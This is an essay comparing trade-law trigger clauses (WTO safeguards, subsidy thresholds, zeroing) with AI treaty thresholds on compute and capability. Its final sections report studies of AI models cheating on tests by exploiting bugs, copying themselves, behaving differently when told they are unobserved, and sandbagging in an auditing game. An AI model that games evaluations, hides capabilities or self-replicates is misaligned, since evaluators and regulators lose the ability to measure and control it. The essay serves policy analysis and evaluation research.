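The Agreement was supposed to steer governments towards temporary, open protection that treated all exporters alike. Hoekman and Mavroidis (2023), in *Reassessing the safeguards mess*, argue that erratic rulings instead encouraged governments to use more discriminatory measures, and that the United States returned to the kind of managed trade the Agreement was meant to abolish.

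The number of investigations only partly supports this. Governments opened a record 34 in 2002, although the Appellate Body had by then ruled against every safeguard it had examined. *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026) counts 4 in 2022, 12 in 2023, 16 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. By June 2026 there had already been 21, some of them in countries that rarely use safeguards, such as Australia, Canada and New Zealand. France, Italy, the Netherlands and Lithuania want the EU to use safeguards more widely against Chinese imports, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *Use what you have*.

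So governments clearly kept using safeguards despite the adverse rulings. But the recent surge is weak evidence about whether such rulings deter them, because a government that loses before a panel can now often appeal to a body that cannot hear the case. Some members, including the EU, Canada and Australia, have agreed on a substitute. Chinese exports have probably also given governments more reason to act. The counts also don't show how often governments chose another measure when they might have used a safeguard. The US steel tariffs that Washington defends on national security grounds fit Hoekman and Mavroidis's account, but one example doesn't show that the case law was responsible.

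### When the literal reading goes too far

Anthropic rewrote its weapons threshold because "significantly help", read literally, covered a model that the company did not think posed the intended risk. Argentina's footwear case also concerned how broadly to read a trigger. Argentina wanted any increase in imports to count, but the Appellate Body applied the rest of the sentence, which requires imports in "such" increased quantities as to cause or threaten serious injury. This narrower reading made the safeguard harder to use and kept Argentina to its tariff promises. Anthropic's narrower trigger meant that fewer models would bring its commitments into force. The effect of narrowing a trigger therefore depends on whether meeting it releases a party from a duty or imposes one.

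The problem is that Anthropic decided for itself what its words had been meant to capture. In *Argentina – Footwear*, a tribunal settled the clause's meaning over the objections of the party that had invoked it. Anthropic's reading may still be right, since a threshold that covers harmless models wastes effort and loses respect, and the company at least disclosed the mismatch.

"Help" needs a baseline, just as "increased" does. Suppose that 5 percent of novices can complete a set of laboratory tasks without AI, and that 11, 17 and 23 percent can with three successive models. A treaty sets the threshold at an improvement of 10 percentage points. If testers compare each model with the best tools already available, each adds 6 points and none crosses the threshold. If they compare each model with no AI at all, the second adds 12 points and crosses it. Developers would have good reason to prefer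 the first comparison, and the phrase "significantly help" doesn't rule it out.

A key term can also lose its meaning, as "super intelligence" did when the US executive order of September 2026 made it a synonym for AI. If a treaty imposed duties on "super intelligence" and left its definition to national law, under the US definition the duties would apply to every AI system, while another state might say that nothing had yet qualified. The lamb dispute offers a sensible precedent. US law did not require the ITC to consider unforeseen developments, but the WTO's Appellate Body held that this was no defence. An AI treaty should likewise define its own terms, and national definitions should not affect the duty.

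### Red lines without natural boundaries

Some proposals try to avoid words like "significantly" by naming things that no AI system should be able to do, such as copying itself. But self-copying is a matter of degree. At one extreme, any program can copy its own files if it has permission to run the right command, as computer viruses have done for decades. At the other extreme, a model might break out of its developer's network, rent servers with stolen money and keep copies running after people tried to shut it down. The many cases in between differ in whether someone told the model to copy itself, gave it the tools or supplied the passwords.

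Critics can fairly object that no point in this series is a natural place for a red line. If drafters put it at copying a file, ordinary software crosses it. If they put it at surviving a determined attempt at shutdown, the duty may begin too late. Anywhere in between, a developer just over the line can complain that its model hardly differs from one just under it. "Improving itself" has the same problem, because people can hand over control of the work one decision at a time.

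Laws routinely draw lines through continuous quantities. The choice of 50 rather than 53 as a speed limit is arbitrary, but drivers can still obey it. A treaty needs a test that different people can run with the same result, at a point early enough that mistakes are tolerable. The Fudan and Shanghai laboratories reached opposite conclusions about self-replication in the same models. If a clause had specified the tools, the permissions and what counted as a working copy, they might still have disagreed, but the source of the disagreement would have been much easier to find.

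The reply seems right to me as a matter of principle, but it has a cost.

 Once the parties have agreed on a precise test, they are bound by its result even when it misses what they were worried about.

### Rewriting a vague trigger

A clause might require a state to secure any model that "can significantly help non-experts to create a biological weapon". For each part of this clause, the table lists something testers could check, with figures that are only illustrative.

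| Vague words | Testable version | What the new version misses |
|---|---|---|
| "non-experts" | People with a science degree but no laboratory training in the field | Experts, whom the model might help to build something worse |
| "help" | The success rate with the model, minus the rate with textbooks and a search engine that has no AI features | Help that makes the work faster or cheaper without making success more likely |
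| "significantly" | A difference of at least 10 percentage points | A difference of 5 points in a model that millions of people can use |
| "create a biological weapon" | Complete a fixed set of laboratory tasks on a harmless stand-in | Obtaining the real materials, releasing the weapon, and other methods of making one |
| "can" | Does so in a trial with the best tools available on the test date | Abilities that better tools draw out later |

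Under the new clause, nobody can switch to a more convenient baseline, and a developer cannot argue that "significantly" was not meant to cover 12 points. Testers also don't have to decide whether the model would "cause" an attack, which would also depend on the attacker's motives and luck.

A threshold of 10 percentage points still leaves some doubt about whether the trigger has been met. Suppose that 5 of 100 people succeed without the model and 20 of 100 succeed with it. The measured difference is 15 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 24, so the true difference could be on either side of the threshold. Narrowing the interval to between 10 and 20 would take roughly 320 people in each group. The clause should state whether the measured difference is enough or whether the whole interval must lie above 10.

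Under the fixed baseline, the duty to secure a new model would apply even if anyone could already download an equally capable one, in which case securing it may protect very little. And once developers know the tasks, they can train a model to do badly on them while leaving similar abilities intact. The vague clause would have covered such a model, at least if someone was willing to enforce it.

Drafters could keep some of that coverage by using both versions. A result above 10 points would bring the security duty into force automatically. If there were reason to think that a model posed a comparable danger in some way the tasks had missed, the broader wording would only require the state to commission further tests and publish a reasoned explanation of the results. A dispute over the word "significantly" could then lead to more testing for a developer, but could not by itself stop a release.

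## Triggers defined in numbers

Governments can avoid arguing over what "serious injury" means by defining a trigger in numbers. Under Article 5 of the WTO's *Agreement on Agriculture*, a government may put an extra duty on certain farm products when imports exceed a set volume or their price falls below a set level. It does not have to show that the imports harmed anyone.

This clause, the special agricultural safeguard, was part of the bargain that created the WTO. Governments agreed to replace quotas and similar limits on farm imports with ordinary tariffs, and those that did could reserve the safeguard for the products concerned. South Centre's *WTO's MC10* (2015) lists 39 members that reserved it for a combined 6,156 products, from 961 for Switzerland and Liechtenstein to two for Uruguay. No least-developed country has it.

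### The volume trigger

To find the threshold, a government first works out what share of domestic consumption came from imports over the previous three years. That share determines a base level.

| Imports as a share of consumption | Base level, as a percentage of average imports |
|---|---|
| 10% or less | 125% |
| More than 10%, up to 30% | 110% |
| More than 30% | 105% |

The government calculates the threshold by multiplying average annual imports by the base level, then adding the latest yearly change in domestic consumption. The threshold must be at least 105 percent of average imports.

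Suppose a country has imported an average of 100,000 tonnes of butter a year, 20 percent of the 500,000 it consumed. At that share, the calculation starts at 110,000 tonnes. If consumption has just risen by 10,000 tonnes, the threshold is 120,000, because growing demand explains some of the extra imports. If consumption has fallen by 20,000 tonnes, the calculation gives 90,000, so the minimum of 105,000 applies. Once imports pass the threshold, the government may raise the tariff by up to a third until the end of the year, for example from 30 to 40 percent.

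In *Argentina – Footwear*, the Appellate Body had to decide whether imports that were falling by the end of the period had "increased". The agricultural formula settles such cases by arithmetic, but the results are not always sensible. The United States' *Tariff Implementation Issues* (2021) examined 375 uses of the volume trigger from 2009 to 2018. In about a fifth of them, imports were lower than in the previous year but still above a threshold calculated from a three-year average. In almost 40 percent, domestic consumption had fallen. Falling consumption lowers the threshold, so a government could restrict imports because its own people were buying less.

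The government that wants to use the formula also supplies the figures. If it leaves out consumption, the 125 percent level applies, so it has a reason to include consumption when that lowers the threshold. In 155 of the 375 cases, imports were below 125 percent of their average, and the United States inferred that the consumption figures had lowered the threshold. Those figures can be rough. Costa Rica first reported consuming 473.83 tonnes of brown rice in 2015 and 489.6 in 2016, then a year later reported exactly 500 tonnes for both years.

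### The price trigger

The second trigger compares the price of each shipment with the product's average import price in 1986–88. If the price falls short by 10 percent of that average or less, there is no extra duty. If it falls short by more, the government may charge 30 percent of the part of the shortfall between 10 and 40 percent of the average, 50 percent of the part between 40 and 60, 70 percent of the part between 60 and 75, and 90 percent of the rest.

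If the trigger price is 100 and a shipment is priced at 70, the shortfall is 30 and the extra duty is 30% × (30 − 10), or 6. The table applies the same schedule to other prices.

| Import price | Shortfall | Extra duty | Price with the extra duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| 70 | 30 | 6 | 76 |
| 50 | 50 | 14 | 64 |
| 30 | 70 | 26 | 56 |
| 20 | 80 | 34 | 54 |

The price-based duty starts at zero and rises gradually, so a trader whose price is just past the threshold pays almost nothing extra. The volume trigger is more abrupt, since one extra tonne can raise the tariff on later shipments by a third. A similar jump in an AI treaty would give a developer just above the threshold a strong reason to dispute the measurement. Developers would gain less from each dispute if security duties increased in steps, although some duties, such as a halt to training, can't be divided that way.

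The price trigger is weak because it still relies on prices from 1986–88. South Centre argues that this makes it inoperable in most circumstances. The effect depends on the currency, because each government compares prices in its own money. If a currency has lost nine-tenths of its value since 1988, a shipment whose dollar price has not changed now costs ten times as much in local money. Its price would have to fall by more than 90 percent to reach the trigger.

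Countries with steadier currencies can still use the old prices. Barbados, which has pegged its dollar to the American one since 1975, was among the heaviest users, along with Taiwan and the United States. Between 2009 and 2018, governments reported about 97 uses of the price trigger a year and 35 of the volume trigger, counting each product once a year. But only eight of the 33 members that then held the right reported using it at all. (The number had fallen from 39 because six of them had joined the EU.)

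An outdated price can also make a temporary measure permanent. If the market price of a product has settled well below its 1980s level, every shipment meets the condition, year after year. Hallaert (2005), in *Special Agricultural Safeguards*, argued that governments had often used the safeguard for prolonged protection, against the spirit of the agreement.

Members must report each year whether they have used the safeguard. Only 10 percent of the reports due for 2009–2018 arrived on time, and Japan was the only member that was never late. In many of these reports, the government only had to state that it had not used the safeguard. States would probably be even slower to report that they had become subject to an expensive obligation.

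### The failed successor

Developing countries without the safeguard wanted one too, and in 2004 WTO members agreed in principle to create a "special safeguard mechanism" for them. By April 2006, when the chair of the agriculture talks circulated the WTO's *Special Safeguard Mechanism* (2006), delegations seemed to agree that the mechanism should be "special", meaning that governments would not use it routinely. The chair advised against trying to define "special" in precise numbers, but the negotiators would still have to choose a trigger.

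The G-33, a coalition of developing countries, proposed allowing an extra duty once imports exceeded 105 percent of their three-year average. Above 130 percent, a government could double its maximum permitted tariff or add 60 percentage points, whichever was higher. Under the existing safeguard, the tariff could rise only by a third.

Ministers met in Geneva in July 2008 to settle the main terms of the Doha Round, the trade negotiations that had begun in 2001. The proposed compromise would have let a developing country exceed its existing tariff ceiling once imports reached 140 percent of their average. India and its allies wanted a trigger much closer to 110 percent and a larger extra duty. The United States refused, and the meeting collapsed.

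Wolfe (2009) argues in *The special safeguard fiasco in the WTO* that officials had left ministers with a badly prepared question, whereas many accounts treat the fiasco as a simple clash between India and the United States. The negotiators had not agreed on what the safeguard was for, which products it would cover, or how its trigger and remedy would work. Ministers had never discussed its principles or commercial effects before that July, and they took incompatible public positions that were hard to back down from.

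Wolfe's account is persuasive because the right number depends on the purpose. A trigger of 110 percent makes sense for protecting small farmers from ordinary swings in world markets, but it is far too low for helping countries through a rare emergency. South Centre calculated that imports of farm products passed 110 percent of their previous three-year average about 150 times a year in the developing countries it sampled. Exporters could fairly say that events this frequent were not special. South Centre replied that most governments would not use the safeguard on most products, because they needed the food or did not grow it themselves.

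Smaller conditions mattered as much as the threshold itself. When South Centre added three conditions from a later draft, covering price movements, delays in trade data and negligible imports, the 150 opportunities fell to nine. Negotiators who agree only on a threshold may therefore have agreed on very little. In December 2015, the G-33 made a simpler request for access to the old safeguard with up-to-date reference prices, but ministers agreed only to keep negotiating.

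Finger (2009), in *A Special Safeguard Mechanism for Agricultural Imports*, objected to the whole approach. Simulations suggested that the proposed formulas would permit more restrictions that did no good than restrictions that helped, and would forbid most of those that would have helped. A formula can permit a restriction at the wrong time, for example, because imports also rise after a bad harvest, when consumers need them most. Finger argued that earlier safeguards had worked despite poor economic criteria because governments had to decide openly and hear from those affected. The new mechanism would have kept the poor criteria but dropped those requirements.

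Finger would have preferred to let each government exceed its tariff ceilings on a fixed number of products at any one time. An AI treaty could do something similar by requiring tests of, say, the twenty largest new models each year. That rule would not need updating as models grow, but it would leave the twenty-first model untested even if it was just as dangerous.

### Triggers that end an exemption

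The closest trade parallel to an AI obligation triggered by a capability threshold is in the WTO's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures, which bans subsidies conditional on exports. Many developing countries received exemptions, which end when a country passes one of two numerical thresholds. A government that wants to keep its subsidies therefore has a reason to deny that it has passed a threshold.

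One threshold is based on a country's share of world trade in a product. When its exports reach at least 3.25 percent of that trade for two consecutive calendar years, the country has "export competitiveness" and must phase out its export subsidies for the product within two years. The least-developed countries and certain other poor countries, including India, get eight years.

A country can notify the WTO that it has crossed this threshold, but doing so means volunteering to give up a subsidy. Any other member can therefore ask the WTO Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, to calculate the share. The Secretariat can do this without the country's cooperation, because importing countries keep their own records of what they buy. But it does so only on request, so the trigger depends on another government caring enough to ask.

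An AI treaty could likewise allow any party to ask a technical body for a determination. The body might be able to roughly estimate compute from chips and electricity use, but it would usually need access to the model to assess capability.

The subsidy agreement is also unclear about what counts as a product. It defines one as a "section heading" of the Harmonized System, the customs classification that almost all countries use, but that system has no level called a section heading. It has 21 broad sections, which are divided into chapters and then into more than 1,200 narrow headings. Suppose a country supplies 8 percent of the world's cotton yarn but only 2 percent of all textiles. It must give up its subsidies on yarn if the product is the yarn heading, but can keep them if the product is the whole textile section. For a country with 4 percent of all textiles and 1 percent of yarn, the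 broad definition is stricter.

India's textiles exposed another gap in the treaty, which set a precise threshold of 3.25 percent of world trade but did not say plainly whether the eight-year phase-out of subsidies began when a country crossed it or when someone established that it had. In 2010 the United States asked the Secretariat to calculate India's share of world trade in textiles and clothing, and the figures showed that the sector had passed the threshold. The United States counted the eight years from 2007, when it said India had become competitive, and so expected the subsidies to end by 2015. India counted from the 2010 calculation, which gave it until 2018.

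"Model" is at least as hard to define as "product". A developer may have a base model, a dozen versions with further training, and products that connect them to other tools. If a treaty sets a threshold for "a model", the developer has an incentive to submit the weakest version. The treaty should apply the threshold to the developer's most capable combination of model and tools, including versions it uses only internally.

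### India and the $1,000 threshold

The other subsidy threshold concerns income. India was on a list of countries that could keep using export subsidies until their gross national product per head reached $1,000 a year. The original text did not specify current or inflation-adjusted dollars. In 2001 ministers decided that a country would leave the list only after reaching $1,000 in constant 1990 dollars for three consecutive years, and would return if its income fell below that level. The Secretariat publishes the calculation each year without waiting for a complaint.

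In 2017 its figures showed that India had been above the threshold in 2013, 2014 and 2015. The United States brought a case the following year against several Indian schemes, including tax and customs benefits for exporters. In *India – Export Related Measures* (2019), India accepted that it had crossed the threshold but argued that it had eight years to phase out the subsidies. Other developing countries had received eight years from 1995, when the agreement took effect, and India argued that its own period should begin when it left the list.

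The panel rejected this argument. The text gave developing countries eight years "from the date of entry into force of the WTO Agreement", and that period had ended at the start of 2003. The panel found that most of the challenged benefits were prohibited subsidies and told India to withdraw them within 90 to 180 days, depending on the scheme. India appealed weeks before the Appellate Body lost the members it needed to hear the case.

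Nobody disputed that India had passed the $1,000 threshold, because an outside body had calculated the figure by a method that members had settled years before. Governments have little reason to manipulate this measure, since no country would make its people poorer to keep an export subsidy, whereas an AI developer might well make a model perform worse on a test to avoid a duty. The drafters mistakenly tied the transition period to a calendar date, even though countries would cross the threshold in different years. As a result, India had no transition period left.

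### How the EU uses compute

The EU AI Act is the most developed legal example of a numerical trigger for AI. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act is domestic law for the EU's members, so the Commission can enforce it against companies directly, which a treaty body probably could not do.

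A model belongs in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to establish, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations qualifies. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. The trigger can therefore take effect before the model is finished, whereas a capability test cannot be run until there is a model to test.

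Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the count of operations covers the main training run, later training and the production of synthetic training data. Developers can estimate the total from how long their chips ran, or from the size of the model and the amount of data. They must aim to be accurate to within 30 percent, so a model reported at 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations might be above the threshold.

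A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risks. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the extra duties apply. This works much like the tariff cap in Beshkar and Bond's model.

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It considers the model's size, data, test results, autonomy, number of users and impact on the EU market, among other things. The Act presumes that this impact is high when the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

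A developer can use the rebuttal to exempt a harmless model above 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate a dangerous one below that threshold. The agricultural safeguard has neither correction. But the Commission can designate a model only if someone notices it, and developers do not have to notify anyone about models below the threshold. The extra duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models a year later, so there has been little time to learn how well the corrections work.

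### How a proxy drifts from its target

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make a good case for starting with compute, because it is related to capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. But they recommend it only as a first filter, because it is an imperfect proxy for risk. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes the same view and adds that any such threshold needs an updating mechanism.

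Triggers need updating because of what *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls governance misspecification. This happens when a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The rule can be overinclusive, covering things it was not meant to cover, or underinclusive, missing things it was meant to cover. A rule that starts out well can develop both faults as technology changes.

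In 1991, US export controls on supercomputers covered any machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. They were meant to keep powerful computers from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. As foreign companies began selling faster computers, the controls increasingly restricted American exports without keeping such machines from anyone. The government raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then raised it three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold for a single machine would have worked. The government kept using the measure until 2006.

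Training compute can drift in the same way. Chips become cheaper, so more developers can afford a run above any fixed threshold. Training methods also improve, so a given capability takes less compute. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous capability halves every year. If it takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations when a treaty is signed, it will take 10²⁵ after two years and 5 × 10²⁴ after three. Developers could then build the capability without reaching a threshold of 10²⁵, even though that threshold left a comfortable margin at signing.

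DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, was trained with an estimated third of the computation set by the EU threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results close to those of the leading closed models of the time. The estimate uses a common rule of thumb, which multiplies the number of parameters active at each step by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For DeepSeek-V3 this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A capable model can therefore fall below the threshold without any attempt at evasion, though developers could also evade it by distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) or by splitting a training run.

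Whether the EU's threshold is now too high or too low depends on its purpose. The Act is aimed at models that match the most advanced ones, and that standard rises with each new generation. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than thirty models above 10²⁵ operations. They could not all have been at the frontier, so the threshold increasingly covers more models than the Act is aimed at. If a treaty used the same threshold for a fixed danger, such as help with biological weapons, it would miss some dangerous models, because the capability would take less and less computation to achieve. Drafters therefore need to decide whether to cover only the most capable models or any model that can do a particular thing.

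AI treaties may also need different thresholds for different kinds of training. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, it set the threshold a thousand times lower.

Courts might not correct a rule that relies on a bad proxy. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required makers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties, but its definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court ruled for the maker because the Act's wording was clear, even though it acknowledged that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

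States can exploit such wording too. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union developed a missile that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a full circuit. On the usual reading, this did not violate the ban. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on wording that covered the missile until 1979.

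*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, so that courts have a basis for interpreting the proxy in light of that purpose. This seems worth doing in an AI treaty, although according to the article there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work. A tribunal might use the stated purpose to decide what counts as a single training run, but it would be unwise to rely on a purpose clause to change a number, since a tribunal could hardly read 10²⁵ as 10²⁴.

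### What experts thought of the thresholds

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in September and October 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Most respondents came from a network of advisers to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, or from leading universities and AI organisations. AI has changed a great deal since then, but the survey still shows which objections experts took seriously.

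The experts were most divided over the statement that some thresholds should be defined by training compute. They widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable. They also rejected a single compute threshold, with an average score of −0.53, and many had no firm view on how many there should be. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative, the highest such share for any statement.

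Respondents from companies leaned slightly against using compute to select systems for further scrutiny, averaging −0.17, while the others favoured it, averaging 0.79. This fits the incentives, since the burden of scrutiny would fall on companies. But every company average that Schuett and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/12, which suggests that perhaps only a dozen company respondents answered.

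A separate public consultation drew 45 participants, who gave reasons in their own words. Nineteen valued compute as a way to identify systems for evaluation before development or deployment, and 25 called it an imperfect proxy for risk. Fourteen warned that a fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Twenty-six wanted compute thresholds used alongside other kinds of threshold, three thought them sufficient on their own, and four strongly opposed them.

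Experts in the main survey preferred to base thresholds on capabilities, and training compute had the least support of the six bases they rated. Yet the quality they most wanted in a threshold was that outsiders could verify it, which averaged 1.56. Capability thresholds are hard for outsiders to verify, and respondents generally agreed that the limits of current evaluations make such thresholds hard to set and apply. Respondents were split on whether crossing a capability threshold should be grounds for pausing development.

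## Measuring a capability that may be hidden

Officials who agree on every figure can still reach opposite findings if they process them differently. The classic example in trade law is zeroing, a way of calculating whether an exporter has dumped its goods. Dumping means selling a product abroad below its "normal value", usually the price in the exporter's home market. A government that finds that dumping has occurred and has injured domestic producers may charge a duty no larger than the gap between the two prices.

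Suppose the normal value of a roll of steel is 100, and the exporter sells one roll for 90 and another for 110. The average export price is 100, so there is no dumping. An official who uses zeroing counts the shortfall of 10 on the first sale but treats the excess of 10 on the second as zero. That leaves a shortfall of 10 on sales of 200, which is a dumping margin of 5 percent.

### The dispute over zeroing

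There is a reasonable case for zeroing, because an exporter might undercut American producers in one region while charging high prices in another, and an average would hide the undercutting. Prusa and Vermulst's *A One-Two Punch on Zeroing* reports that supporters also argued that zeroing was a standard administrative practice.

The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, holding that a dumping margin describes an exporter's sales of a product as a whole, including those above normal value. After it ruled for the European Communities in April 2006, the United States responded with a 16-page critique. *US Blasts AB Body Ruling on 'Zeroing'* (Wallach, 2006) reported the American complaint that the ruling could make important provisions of the WTO Antidumping Agreement ineffective.

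The United States stopped zeroing in most new investigations in 2007 but kept it in the annual reviews that set the final duties. *US Compliance with WTO Rulings on Zeroing in Anti-Dumping*, by Hoekman and Wauters, explains that the Appellate Body found in two 2009 cases that keeping it there did not comply with its rulings. *United States – Continued Existence and Application of Zeroing Methodology*, by Prusa and Vermulst, counts the report in another case that year as the Appellate Body's eighth on zeroing. The United States dropped the practice from most reviews in 2012 but still used it where it suspected exporters of hiding low prices behind high ones. According to Mondaq, the Appellate Body rejected that use too, in a case about Korean washing machines.

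The argument lasted so long partly because the Agreement never mentions zeroing. According to Saggi and Wu's *Yet Another Nail in the Coffin of Zeroing*, even a panel that ruled for Brazil in a dispute over orange juice followed the earlier decisions largely for the sake of stability and predictability.

AI testers face similar choices. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the test environment, more often than in any other public model it had run on the same software. The result depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks properly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. It scores 50 percent if testers count cheating as failure, 62.5 percent if they exclude those tasks, and 70 percent if they accept the answers. A duty that begins at 60 percent would apply under the second and third scoring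 rules but not the first.

METR's unit of measurement also involves a choice of this kind. METR rates the difficulty of most tasks by how long they took the people who completed them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to account for people who tried and failed, which raised the models' ratings by 28 to 47 percent. A model rated at 12 hours would move to between 15 and 18. The ratings' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, so anyone who only wants to follow the trend can ignore the choice. Drafters who set a treaty threshold in hours, however, have to decide whether to count failed attempts.

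Whether testers should disregard some results depends on what they are measuring. The Appellate Body wanted to describe all of an exporter's sales, so the sale at 110 counted. A capability threshold usually concerns the most that a model can do. If a model completes a dangerous task with one set of tools, it has that capability even if it fails with five other sets. An AI treaty might therefore have good reason to adopt a rule similar to zeroing, provided its text states the rule explicitly.

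### Weak elicitation and light testing

A low score may mean that a model lacks the capability. But the testers may also have failed to draw it out, or the developer may not have looked hard for it. The model may have held back, or the test may have been too easy or too short to show what it could do. These problems need different remedies, and evaluators cannot tell from the score alone which one is present.

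OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested their leading models on parts of self-replication in 2024 and early 2025, and reported that the models could do few of them. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University then tested 32 systems built on openly available models on the whole task, giving each ten attempts. Eleven systems made at least one working copy of themselves without help. The highest success rate was 70 percent, reached by two systems, and one using a model small enough to run on a personal computer succeeded 30 percent of the time.

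Pan and colleagues suspected that the companies had not drawn out their models' full abilities. The Fudan team's software made the model describe its situation, list what was missing and plan three steps ahead before each action. The evidence is suggestive, since the models the team tested ranked below the companies' models on public leaderboards. But the team did not test the companies' models, and the tasks differed. OpenAI, for instance, had asked its models to install a different, openly available model, while the Fudan systems had to copy themselves. The companies had also published too little about their software for anyone to work out what caused the difference in results.

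That lack of detail makes it difficult to tell a developer that tried hard and found nothing from one that barely tried. METR's procedure is an example of a serious attempt. Its staff first adjust the tools on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs, and check for cheating and for runs that ended because the model used up its budget. This usually takes at least one or two weeks. A developer that would rather not find a capability could skip most of these steps and still report a genuine score, and inspectors without access to the model could not check that score. There is little public evidence that developers do this deliberately.

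The number of attempts can decide the result of a capability test. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has about a 35 percent chance of failing ten attempts in a row, but only about a 4 percent chance of failing thirty. If the clause depends on whether a model "can" do something, a developer has a reason to stop at ten.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. More than 100 experts contributed to the survey *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 countries nominated advisers. Its official announcement, carried by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, said that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Dangerous capabilities could then go unnoticed before release. This weakens the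 assumption that a model's behaviour under test is typical, but it does not show that models commonly hide such capabilities.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) measured one version of the effect by telling models either that they were under observation or that they were not, then using a range of tricks to get harmful answers from them. Most models were no more likely to give in when told they were not under observation. DeepSeek-R1 was the main exception, giving in to 13 percent of attempts when told it was under observation and 35 percent when told it was not.

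In a second experiment, the models had to judge whether answers were safe. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rated 35 percent of them safe when it believed it was under observation and 62 percent when it did not. The laboratory's scoring method counts this as no risk because the model was stricter under observation. But a gap that large in either direction should concern a tester who wants to know how the model will behave outside the test.

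Both experiments measured how the models chose to respond, not what they could do. The researchers also told the models which situation they were in, whereas a model in a real evaluation has to work that out. The experiments therefore provide no estimate of how often models conceal abilities.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

To test methods for detecting hidden capabilities, researchers need models whose true abilities they already know. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from Britain's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, created such models for *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They formed two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. To ensure that each of these two was hiding an ability, it had to be capable of scoring at least 10 percentage points higher on one of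 the tests. The other three had not been trained to underperform, though the red team could give them odd habits that might arouse suspicion. The blue team had to identify the two models that had been trained to underperform.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to question the five models and examine their internal activity, but was not allowed to train them. It classified one correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and accusing all three honest ones. It then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could train the models on up to sixteen correct answers from a test. This exposed the sandbagging model it had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by accusing every model.

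Training on a single correct example from a test restored every sandbagging model to its full performance on that test. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability.

A treaty can use this by making the duty depend on the model's score after specified training. Inspectors then do not have to explain why the first score was low. If the duty depended on whether the model sandbagged, they would need a reliable detector, which they do not have. When a model shows a complicated skill after training on a single example, it would be hard to argue that the training created the ability. Even if it had, anyone who stole the weights could carry out the same training.

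These results call for caution because the study involved ten models, including five from an easier practice round, and a single blue team. The sandbagging models all came from one base model, and the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore than models that underperform for reasons of their own. On the other hand, the red team was trying to fool the blue team, which may have made detection harder than it would be for a model that had learned to underperform by accident. A treaty has to account for developers who would also try to fool evaluators.

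### When models outgrow the test

Some tests have too few difficult questions for the most capable models. Most of the tasks behind METR's original ratings took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model can do nearly all of them, evaluators can learn little from its successes about where its limit lies.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set included few very long tasks, and METR had only roughly guessed how long people would need for many of those. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

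How much this would matter to a treaty depends on the threshold. A duty that began at two hours would apply to Opus 4.6 whether it could manage 12 hours or 40, but the test could not settle whether a duty that began at 24 hours applied. A sensible clause would specify what happens when a model exceeds the test's range. Otherwise, a developer whose model was too capable for the test could argue that no reliable measurement had shown it to be over the threshold.

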